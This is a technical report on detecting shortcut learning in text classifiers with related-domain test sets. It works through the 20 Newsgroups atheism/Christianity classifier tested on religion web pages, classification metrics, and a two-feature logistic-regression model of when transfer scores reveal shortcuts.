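# Detecting shortcut learning in classifiers with a test set from a related domain

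## Shortcuts, distribution shift and the limits of an ordinary test set

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort email into spam and ordinary mail, reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Developers build it by collecting examples, labelling each with its correct class, and running a learning algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. A program that only memorised these training data would match them perfectly but be useless on anything new, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and score the finished classifier on them. These held-out examples are called an in-domain test set because they come from the same source as the training data.

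This procedure does not detect shortcut learning. A classifier can do well on both sets of examples by relying on something that happens to accompany the label in that collection but has nothing to do with what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that was trained to find pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could get a reasonably good score this way. Its score on scans from new hospitals was surprisingly low.

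Any developer can run the same check by testing the unchanged classifier on a related-domain test set, which consists of labelled examples of the same task from a different source that were not used in training or tuning. The score on this set is the transfer score, and the in-domain score minus the transfer score is the transfer gap. A good transfer score is meant to show that a text classifier uses the meaning of the text, but whether it does show this depends on what a shortcut is and on what else changes between the two sources.

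### Why a random split hides a shortcut

People usually make a test set by shuffling the collected data and holding out a fixed fraction, often a fifth. Shuffling makes the training and test data alike, even in their accidental patterns. Suppose a company has 1,000 complaints and 1,000 compliments from its customers, and all the complaints, but none of the compliments, came through a web form that puts a line beginning "Ref:" at the top. After an 80/20 split, about 800 complaints in the training data and 200 in the test set carry that line. A classifier that looks only for "Ref:" makes no mistakes on the test set, while one that relies on what the customers wrote makes a few. The test scores can't show that the second classifier is better, and collecting ten times as many messages in the same way would make the scores more precise without fixing this.

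Real datasets also contain shortcuts, though usually less obvious ones. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) examined a collection of Urdu news articles in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real news consisted largely of brief wire dispatches. A language model fine-tuned on 80% of the collection classified 92.9% of the rest correctly. Haroon then tested the model, without further training, on a second Urdu collection, where both fake and real articles are about 165 words long. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although only about half were.

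Haroon attributes the collapse to article length, which fits the pattern, since every article in the second collection is long by the standards of the first. But the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the collapse itself. When Haroon cut all articles in the first collection to 50 words before training and testing, accuracy barely changed, to 92.2%. The model therefore did not need most of the difference in length, although a 50-word cap does not remove all of it, because the real articles average 35 words.

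*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples from similar sources on seven language tasks, and the random split gave the more optimistic estimate on all seven. Some of the differences were large, including on a task that involved detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On random splits of a book corpus, a classifier built on the language model BERT removed 81% of the error that random guessing would make, compared with 45% on sentences from another book collection. Shortcut learning does not account for all of the differences between the estimates, because some of the new samples were more recent and language changes over time.

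One could instead split the existing collection in a way that makes the test harder. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for doing so, gives a toy demonstration in which the same type of classifier reaches 98% on a random split of an artificial dataset, but between 59% and 91% on five splits that make the training and test parts as dissimilar as possible. Such splits are useful, but Søgaard and colleagues found that they still gave more optimistic results than new samples on four of their seven tasks. No split is guaranteed to expose a shortcut. In the complaints example, every complaint among the 2,000 messages has a reference line, so every complaint in a test set drawn from them will have one too.

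### Intended and unintended solutions

Geirhos and colleagues give the standard account of shortcut learning. In their central example, they trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance on pictures that broke the link between position and class, because it had learned to classify by position.

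Nothing in the training data marked that as a mistake. Shape was the intended solution only because the people who set the task had shape in mind, and the authors concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". What the network learns also depends on how it is built. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors all over the image.

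From the example they build a series of nested sets. The widest contains every possible decision rule, most of them useless. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, including those that merely memorise it. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass a test on data from the same distribution, which means data generated by the same process and sampled by the same procedure. Ordinary evaluation stops at this set, which still includes rules based on shape, position and pixel count. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses systematically different data, narrows the set to the intended solution.

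A shortcut can arise only if the data make one available and the learning method leads the model to use it. Standard training rewards the use of any feature that separates the classes, with no added reward for using the other features that define them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore warn against crediting a model with a high-level ability such as language understanding when a shortcut would explain the score equally well, and they want out-of-distribution tests to become standard.

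"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) lists three requirements for an out-of-distribution test: a clear shift in the data, a well-defined correct answer, and difficulty for most current models. The third makes sense for a public benchmark, which exists to drive progress. It matters less to a developer checking one classifier, because a related-domain test that most classifiers pass is still informative about the one that fails it.

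### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the in-distribution test and fails the out-of-distribution one. This definition causes a problem for anyone who wants to use transfer as a test. If shortcuts fail to transfer by definition, then no shortcut can pass every transfer test, but we learn nothing about any classifier from that. In practice, a developer runs only one or two transfer tests, and a rule based on an accident of data collection can pass those. If a second company uses the same web form, the "Ref:" rule transfers perfectly. Whether the rule counts as a shortcut would then depend on which other companies the developer thought to include.

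*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the right answer beyond what the core part gives, but it adds none once the system is in use. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the system is used. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows by calculation that the same learned rule can be harmless on one new source and fail on another.

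Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut. They list three in use: a feature that fails when the distribution changes, one with no causal link to the label, and one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can overturn. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, they meant that it does not generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it (some papers gave several reasons). Bell and Wang also object that requiring a correlation to generalise without limit would make every correlation spurious, because no rule holds in every conceivable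 distribution.

Statistics alone also cannot separate good correlations from bad ones. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines restaurant reviews in which people tend to like the pizza and dislike the sushi. If three in four sentences about pizza are favourable, "pizza" predicts a favourable review, as "amazing" does, and the correlations alone don't show which word is the safer guide. A reader knows that people in another town could easily hate pizza but would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein argues that almost every word has some correlation with the label, so it takes knowledge of the subject to pick out the correlations that could make a classifier unreliable.

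This report uses that knowledge to define a *shortcut* as a rule that predicts the label in the training data through a feature that is not part of what the label means. An *intended feature* is relevant to what the label means and should stay predictive wherever the task is the same. An *artefact* is a trace of how somebody collected or formatted a dataset, such as the "Ref:" line or a message header, and a shortcut can rely on it. Some shortcuts don't rely on artefacts. For example, cows really do stand on grass, but a classifier that detects cows by the grass is still taking a shortcut.

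Under this definition, the "Ref:" rule is a shortcut at both companies, and transfer is evidence about whether a rule is a shortcut, not part of the definition. Applying the definition requires a judgement about what the label means, which is sometimes hard to make. Length is clearly not part of what makes a news story fake, but a sensational tone is more debatable. A developer who waits for the transfer score before deciding such a case will be tempted to decide in the classifier's favour.

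### Three kinds of shift

A classifier can also lose points on new data without having taken any shortcut, because the data differ in other ways. Write *x* for a document and *y* for its label. A source of labelled documents has a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), and one can factor it in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. The examples below adapt those in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023).

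- *Label shift* changes the proportions of the classes, P(*y*), and leaves P(*x* | *y*) alone. In March half the tweets about a politician are favourable, in June only a fifth, but the favourable ones in June are worded like the favourable ones in March.
- *Covariate shift* changes what the inputs look like, P(*x*), and leaves P(*y* | *x*) alone. In 2017 Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters. Longer tweets appeared, but any given tweet was as favourable or unfavourable as it would have been before.
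- *Concept shift* changes how inputs relate to labels, P(*y* | *x*), and includes a change in what the label means. If "positive" used to cover product reviews with four or five stars and now covers only those with five, the text of a four-star review stays the same and its label flips.

The terminology is inconsistent. González and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift" and count half a dozen other names for it. The categories also overlap. For example, favourable and unfavourable authors might be equally likely to write a particular lukewarm tweet. If half of the tweets are favourable in March and one fifth in June, the chance that this tweet is favourable also falls from one half to one fifth. The change in class proportions has therefore changed P(*y* | *x*) as well, although the meaning of "favourable" has stayed the same.

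Shifts that involve shortcuts are easy to misclassify because the type of shift depends on which features are considered. Suppose the second company's complaints have no "Ref:" line. Anyone who reads a whole message would label it as before, so for the full text this is covariate shift. For a classifier that uses only that line, the change amounts to concept shift, because the line's presence or absence no longer relates to the label in the same way. A classifier that had learned an intended feature would still have worked on the second company's messages.

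### The scores

Every score below except the last summarises a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of true and predicted class. Take a test set of 100 customer messages, 20 complaints and 80 compliments, and a classifier that produces these counts:

| | Predicted complaint | Predicted compliment |
|---|---|---|
| **True complaint** | 15 | 5 |
| **True compliment** | 10 | 70 |

*Accuracy* is the share of messages the classifier labels correctly. *Recall* for a class is the share of its true members the classifier finds, and *precision* is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. *Balanced accuracy* averages recall over the classes, and *macro F1* averages F1 over them.

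*ROC-AUC* needs more than the matrix. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each input and predict a class when the score passes a threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen complaint gets a higher complaint score than a randomly chosen compliment, with ties counting half, so it does not depend on the threshold. (The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the share of complaints found against the share of compliments wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves.)

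The last two columns give the scores of a program that ignores its input and always returns the same answer.

| Score | This classifier | Always "compliment" | Always "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Recall, complaints | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision, complaints | 15/25 = 0.60 | undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.20 |
| F1, complaints | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
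| Balanced accuracy | (0.75 + 0.875)/2 = 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | (0.67 + 0.90)/2 = 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| ROC-AUC | depends on the scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.85 is only a small improvement if a classifier that ignores its input gets 0.80. With two classes, constant predictions always score 0.5 on balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC. Their accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the class proportions, which matters when comparing test sets with different proportions.

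Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that the name "macro F1" is also used for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the matrix above, this formula gives 0.79 instead of 0.78, but the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

These baselines are useful for checking published results. Haroon gives the macro F1 of the collapsed Urdu classifier as 0.005, far below anything chance would produce. But the published counts and accuracy imply an F1 of about 0.005 for the real articles alone and about 0.67 for the fake ones, so the macro F1 is about 0.34. A program that always returns the same answer scores 0.33 when the two classes are the same size.

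## The original case: a newsgroup classifier tested on religion web pages

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) included a related-domain test in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier. They wanted to show that explanations help people recognise a classifier that will fail in use, so they needed one whose failure they could measure. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It labelled 94.0% of the held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects, where random guessing would get 50%.

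### The newsgroup messages and their artefacts

The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection for testing text classifiers. It contains a thousand messages from each of 20 groups on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, according to *20 Newsgroups*, the collection's page in a data archive at the University of California, Irvine. A message's label is the group it appeared in. The messages still have their header lines, signatures and passages quoted from earlier messages.

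*Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, includes a newsgroup message about morality. The message begins with six header lines, including the sender's organisation and a line labelled "NNTP-Posting-Host". The next line attributes the quoted text to Keith, a poster with a Caltech address, and a long exchange follows in which he and the sender argue about instinct and murder. The words "keith" and "caltech" therefore occur in messages that other people wrote. When scikit-learn's developers trained a linear classifier on four of the newsgroups, both words were among its five strongest signs of atheism, along with "god", "atheists" and "people".

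Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the individual words in each message, ignoring their order. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Theirs used a radial basis function kernel, which allows the boundary to curve but makes it hard to see which words matter. To identify them, LIME makes many copies of one message, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on the copies. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the remaining words, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula can use only a few words, which serve as the explanation.

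For one message, the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Such words can decide a prediction. In an example from *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, a different classifier, a random forest of 500 decision trees, correctly labelled a message as atheism with a probability of 0.57. Without the header words "Host" and "NNTP", that probability would fall to about 0.31, and the forest would choose Christianity.

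The held-out messages could not reveal the problem because they had the same artefact. A companion article, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), reports that "posting" appears in 21.6% of the training messages and almost 20% of the test messages, but only twice in the Christianity class in each set. The collection's standard split is by date, with the test messages coming after the training messages. Such a split can expose a shortcut that stops working over time, but the difference between the two groups' headers persisted across both periods.

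The word "Posting" alone cannot explain an accuracy of 94%, since about four-fifths of the test messages don't contain it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier also used the names of prolific posters, even after they removed the headers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, also name punctuation as a clue, because regular contributors to a group have their own writing habits. They reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair language classifiers, and five used 20 Newsgroups, which has many such artefacts.

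Explanations of a few single messages may not represent how a classifier behaves overall. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) addresses this by summarising what drives a classifier's predictions across the whole collection. The classifier was again a random forest of 500 trees, with an accuracy of 92%, and the summary was a single decision tree. Most of the words in that tree had little to do with either subject. "God" and "Christians" appeared only in the lower levels, where a split affects fewer messages.

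scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* gives an idea of how much these artefacts can add to a score, although on a different task with four classes: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The developers trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word, and compared three conditions:

| Training messages | Test messages | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
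| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Without headers, signatures and quotes | 0.773 |
| Without headers, signatures and quotes | Without headers, signatures and quotes | 0.770 |

The first two rows use the same trained classifier, so the loss of 0.109 comes entirely from what the developers deleted from the test messages. Retraining on stripped messages did not recover any of it. This suggests that the first classifier had learned the topical words about as well as the retrained one did, and had also used the artefacts. That is plausible for naive Bayes, which estimates each word's weight more or less separately, but it may not hold for a support vector machine, which fits all its weights together.

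The loss also overstates the contribution of artefacts. Quoted passages contain arguments about God and morality as well as names and addresses, so deleting them removes intended features too. On the other hand, the developers warn that their filter is "far from perfect". After they applied it to the linear classifier's data, "keith" and "caltech" dropped out of the top five words for atheism. The new top five were "don" (presumably from "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post", of which only "religion" is clearly related to the subject.

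### The web pages and the four scores

To estimate how the classifier would do outside Usenet, Ribeiro and colleagues downloaded 819 pages from atheist websites and 819 from Christian websites. They found the sites through DMOZ, a volunteer-run web directory, and other hand-compiled lists. They tuned the classifier's settings only on newsgroup data, so the pages meet the definition of a related-domain test set.

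They tested two versions of the support vector machine. They trained the original version on the unaltered newsgroup messages. For the cleaned version, they first removed by hand many of the features they expected not to generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages (transfer score) | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% | 36.7 points |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% | 19.6 points |

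Cleaning the training data lowered accuracy on the newsgroup messages by 5.4 points and raised it on the web pages by 11.7. Anyone choosing between the original and cleaned classifiers by their accuracy on newsgroup messages would have picked the original, which did worse on the web pages.

The size of the test set determines how much of this could be chance. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent examples, an approximate 95% interval is

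*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *n* = 1,638, this comes to 2.4 points either way for the original classifier and 2.2 for the cleaned one. The original classifier's transfer score therefore lies between about 54.9% and 59.7%, and the cleaned one's between about 66.8% and 71.2%. These intervals are far apart. The original classifier's interval is also entirely above 50%, so that classifier had learned a little that carries over to web pages.

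The in-domain scores are uncertain too. The standard test set for these two groups has 717 messages, according to *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), a later study of the same data. That gives margins of error of about 1.7 and 2.3 points for the in-domain scores, and about 3 points for each of the two transfer gaps. These margins assume that the examples are independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger if many of the web pages came from the same few sites. They also cover only the random variation from sampling pages like these, and a different choice of websites could have given quite different scores.

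The manual cleaning is harder to evaluate. A person who removes "Posting" because it is a header word uses only knowledge of the task. But someone who had already looked at the web pages could have removed words that don't appear in them, which would make the 69.0% too favourable. The paper's description of the cleaning does not rule this out. The paper's experiment with crowd workers is less vulnerable to this problem.

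### People who never saw the web pages

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. In the first experiment, each worker saw six messages with explanations of both classifiers' predictions side by side, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each explanation contained at most six words. The researchers tested two ways of producing the explanations and two ways of choosing the messages, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations.

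The workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four conditions. They did best with LIME explanations of messages chosen to cover as many important words as possible without repetition. The other classifier had scored higher on several hundred held-out in-domain messages, so reading explanations for a few minutes was a better guide here than in-domain accuracy.

In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten-word explanations for ten messages and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five new workers to get 50 classifiers, then repeated the step to get 250. The workers had no access to the web pages and did not know they existed.

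Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that average accuracy on the web pages rose after every round. With the better method of choosing messages, workers removed about 200 words for each final classifier. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words, so the choices were not very idiosyncratic. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for three rounds.

This is better evidence than the comparison between the original and cleaned classifiers, because the workers could not have fitted their choices to the test set. They judged the words only by their meaning, and removing the words they rejected improved the classifier on a source they had never seen. At least part of the original transfer gap therefore came from shortcuts, since deleting words such as "Posting" would not have helped if the web pages had merely been harder to classify.

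### The same web pages in FIND

Four years later, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni used the web pages to test FIND, a method for repairing neural text classifiers. They trained a convolutional network with 30 pattern detectors. Each detector scans for phrases of two, three or four words, and the network bases its decision on the strongest match for each detector. They had removed the headers and footers from the newsgroup messages but left in the quoted passages, and names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider were still prominent among the phrases the network associated with atheism.

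For each detector, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers then said whether the cloud related to Christianity, related to atheism or could relate to either. If the majority answer did not match the class that the detector supported, they disabled the detector. They then readjusted the last layer of the network on the original newsgroup training data. They repeated the procedure with three networks and averaged the results.

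| Network | Macro F1 on newsgroup messages | Macro F1 on web pages | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 detectors | 0.853 | 0.731 | 0.122 |
| On average 14.33 detectors disabled | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.029 |

As in 2016, there was a small loss on the newsgroup messages and a larger gain on the web pages. The gain was greatest for atheism, whose F1 rose by about 0.15. This makes sense if the network had recognised atheism largely by the names of people who posted about it. Hardly any web page would contain those names, so the network would have missed many of the atheist pages.

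Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report the effect of disabling 14 detectors at random, so some of the gain could come from having a simpler network. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten detectors that workers rated highest lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.743. The choice of detectors therefore matters, at least on reviews from the same source as the training data.

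The FIND scores also seem to use the less common of the two formulas for macro F1. On the web pages, the unrepaired network had a reported macro F1 of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.567 for atheism. Under the usual formula, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, its F1 for Christianity would have to be 0.895. But with that atheism score and the 819 atheism pages and 1,000 Christianity pages in the released file, its F1 for Christianity could not exceed about 0.80. Its usual macro F1 was therefore at most about 0.68, so the published figures overstate how well it transferred.

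FIND lists 1,819 web pages, but Ribeiro and colleagues report 1,638. The breakdown by class comes from Chan's *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a Northeastern University student project that used the released pages. The number of atheism pages matches the 2016 paper, so Ribeiro and colleagues presumably left out 181 Christianity pages to make the classes equal.

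The difference affects how to interpret an accuracy score. On 819 pages of each kind, a program that always answers "Christianity" is right 50% of the time. On the full file it is right 1,000 times out of 1,819, or 55.0%. If the original classifier had scored 57.3% on the full file, it would have beaten this program by only 2.3 points, which is about the margin of error for a test set of that size. That would be little evidence that it had learned anything that works on web pages. Macro F1 is less sensitive to the change, since the constant answer's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35.

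### The remaining errors

Ribeiro and colleagues take high accuracy on the web pages to indicate that "the classifier is generalizing using semantic content" rather than artefacts of the newsgroup data. Neither of their classifiers had high accuracy on the web pages, so the experiment does not test this inference. It supports the weaker claim that removing known artefacts improved transfer.

Even the cleaned classifier mislabelled about 508 of the web pages (31%). Some of its remaining features may have been artefacts. But people who argue on Usenet also write differently from people who present a church or an atheist society to the public, and a word that is relevant in one place may be rare in the other. The label also means something slightly different on the web pages. A Christian who joined a debate in the atheism group produced an "atheism" message, whereas a web page's label depends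 on the kind of site it came from. Some pages may also contain too little text for anyone to classify.

A reference classifier, trained and tested on the web pages, would show how much of the 31% was avoidable. Ribeiro and colleagues did not report one, so we can't tell from their results what caused these errors.

Chan later trained a decision tree on 1,455 of the released pages, and it classified 87.4% of the other 364 correctly, so the pages are easier to tell apart than a score of 69.0% would suggest. However, Chan split the pages at random, so the tree could exploit artefacts of the web pages just as the original classifier had exploited those of the newsgroups. For one page that the tree correctly labelled as atheism, LIME listed "reserved", "45", "ethical" and "single" as words in favour of the prediction. If much of the tree's accuracy comes from words like "reserved" and "45", then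 87% is more than a classifier restricted to intended features could reach on these pages.

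## When a transfer score can reveal a shortcut: a model with two features

The newsgroup classifier did badly on web pages, which have no Usenet headers, but it would probably have scored well on a second archive of the same two newsgroups. Whether a test set reveals a shortcut therefore depends on how well the shortcut predicts the labels in that set. Li calculates this relationship exactly for a classifier with only two features.

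### The two features

The label *Y* is +1 or −1, each half of the time. Say that +1 stands for atheism and −1 for Christianity. The intended feature *Z* is also +1 or −1, depending on which subject the vocabulary of a message suggests. The shortcut *S* is +1 or −1 depending on the header. Each feature agrees with the label with a certain probability:

P(*Z* = *Y*) = (1 + γ)/2

P(*S* = *Y*) = (1 + ρ)/2

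The numbers γ and ρ are the features' correlations with the label. A feature with a correlation of 1 is always right, one with 0 is no better than a coin toss, and one with −1 is always wrong. Li gives γ the same value in every domain and lets ρ vary. Among messages with the same label, *Z* and *S* are right or wrong independently of each other.

This set-up simplifies an older experiment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green so that the colour predicted the label better than the digit did. The best classifier that ignored colour would get 75% right on both the training and the test images. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduced the experiment to two binary features and calculated that ordinary training produces a classifier that follows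 the colour. That classifier is wrong 90% of the time in a domain where the link between colour and label reverses. Li considers separately when training produces a shortcut and when a test exposes it, two questions that this example combines.

### What training selects

Li's numerical example has γ = 0.55 and a training ρ of 0.80, so the intended feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Out of 10,000 training messages, we would expect these counts:

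| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended feature right** | 6,975 | 775 |
| **Intended feature wrong** | 2,025 | 225 |

A rule that follows the intended feature and one that follows the shortcut differ only on the 2,800 messages where the features disagree. The shortcut is right on 2,025 of these and the intended feature on 775. In general, the shortcut rule's accuracy minus the intended rule's is (ρ − γ)/2, which is positive exactly when ρ is greater than γ.

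A learning algorithm doesn't choose between two ready-made rules, however. It sets weights. Li's classifier computes the score *w*<sub>Z</sub>*Z* + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S* and predicts the class that matches its sign, so if both weights are positive, the feature with the larger weight wins every disagreement. Li uses logistic regression, which looks for the weights that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−*Y* × score))

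This loss is large when the score strongly favors the wrong class. Li also adds a ridge penalty, which is proportional to *w*<sub>Z</sub>² + *w*<sub>S</sub>² and stops the weights from growing without limit.

Now take any weights with *w*<sub>Z</sub> larger than *w*<sub>S</sub> and swap them. The penalty stays the same, and so does the loss on messages where the features agree. On the rest, the shortcut is right more often, so the swap lowers the average loss, by

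(ρ − γ)/2 × (*w*<sub>Z</sub> − *w*<sub>S</sub>)

Li proves that when ρ exceeds γ, the best setting gives the shortcut strictly more weight than the intended feature, so the classifier gives the same answer as the shortcut rule on every message. If ρ is below γ, the intended feature gets more weight.

The intended feature never changes the answer in Li's example, but it still has a considerable weight. Without the penalty, the best weights are ln(0.775/0.225) ≈ 1.24 for the intended feature and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for the shortcut. An explanation of a single prediction would list the intended feature as evidence, although it affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 97% when the features agree and 72% when they don't.

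More training data of the same kind would only make the outcome more certain. Li shows that training selects the shortcut rule with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−*n*(ρ − γ)²/8) when it chooses between the two simple rules on *n* examples. With 600 examples and the values above, this is over 99%. Adding data from other sources can change the outcome, because ρ is then the weighted average of the sources' values. If developers added an equal number of messages from a source with ρ = 0.20, the average would fall to 0.50, just below γ, and training would select the intended rule.

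### One classifier on different test domains

On a new domain, the shortcut rule's accuracy is (1 + ρ<sub>test</sub>)/2, while the intended rule's stays at (1 + γ)/2. The shortcut rule therefore does worse than the intended rule only if ρ<sub>test</sub> is below γ, whatever the training data looked like. It does worse than chance only if ρ<sub>test</sub> is negative.

| Domain | Shortcut rule | Intended rule | Transfer gap of the shortcut rule |
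|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain, ρ = 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% | – |
| Test domain, ρ = 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% | 5 points |
| Test domain, ρ = 0.55 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |
| Test domain, ρ = 0 | 50% | 77.5% | 40 points |
| Test domain, ρ = −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% | 55 points |

Every row describes the same trained classifiers. With ρ = 0.70, a developer who compares transfer scores will prefer the shortcut rule, which is the right choice for use in that domain. With ρ = 0.55, the two rules have equal scores, so the scores cannot distinguish them. With ρ = 0, the header carries no information about the label, and a classifier that follows it does no better than guessing. With ρ = −0.30, such a classifier would be more accurate if all its answers were reversed. Li also simulated training on samples of 20 to 600 examples, with 1,400 repetitions at each size, and found the same pattern when testing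 the resulting classifiers on domains with ρ = 0.70 and ρ = −0.30.

The last column can get around the tie only because Li holds γ fixed. The intended rule then has no transfer gap in this model, so a gap of 12.5 points, or even of 5, would reveal the shortcut. With real text, we can't assume that the intended feature is equally reliable in both domains.

### A low transfer score without a shortcut

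The model also applies to a domain where the intended feature is weaker. Suppose a classifier has learned only the intended rule, and γ falls from 0.55 to 0.10 on the test domain. Its accuracy drops from 77.5% to 55%. A classifier that follows the shortcut would also score 55% on a domain where ρ is 0.10, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which rule the classifier learned.

On the religion web pages, for example, γ could fall because a church's site has more text about service times and parking than about doctrine. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with detecting faked speech, also points out that a change of domain lowers almost any model's score, and that the drop does not mean the model learned the wrong features.

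Without the crowd workers' experiment, the newsgroup classifier's low score on those pages would therefore be ambiguous.

### When the intended feature is never wrong

If γ = 1, the intended feature always matches the label, so the classifier can label every example correctly without the shortcut. Training still gives the shortcut some weight because the logistic loss keeps falling as the score for the correct label increases, and a feature that is usually right increases that score on most examples.

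For example, with a training ρ of 0.80 and a ridge penalty of 0.025(*w*<sub>Z</sub>² + *w*<sub>S</sub>²), the best weights are about 1.81 for the intended feature and 0.76 for the shortcut. When the features agree, the score favours the correct class by 2.57, a confidence of 93%. When they disagree, it still favours the correct class, but by 1.04, a confidence of 74%. Li proves that for any positive penalty and any training ρ between 0 and 1, the shortcut's weight is positive but smaller than the intended feature's, so the classifier makes no errors on any domain, even one where the shortcut is always wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot reveal that the shortcut has any weight. ROC-AUC cannot either, because every atheism message still gets a higher score than every Christianity message.

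A measure that takes confidence into account can reveal a shortcut even when accuracy does not. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the intended feature is slightly noisy, and two classifiers make identical predictions although only one gives the shortcut any weight. After the shortcut's link with the label reverses, both are still right 90% of the time, but half the average squared error is 0.18 for the classifier that ignores the shortcut and about 0.3 for the other.

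Such a weight can be harmful even though it has caused no errors. Li's model leaves out messages so short that their vocabulary suggests neither subject. For these messages, only the shortcut's weight remains, so the header determines the answer.

The guarantee of zero errors also depends on there being so few features. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied the same two-feature case without a ridge penalty. The shortcut's weight, relative to the intended feature's, shrinks towards zero, but only about as fast as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. They then added a binary shortcut to images of handwritten digits, using enough intended features to separate the classes perfectly. When the shortcut's link with the label reversed, the classifier made errors, and it made more of them the stronger the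 link had been in training. Classifying every image by the intended features alone takes large weights. A classifier can use smaller ones if it relies on the shortcut for most images and the intended features for the exceptions, and this kind of training leads to the solution with the smallest weights.

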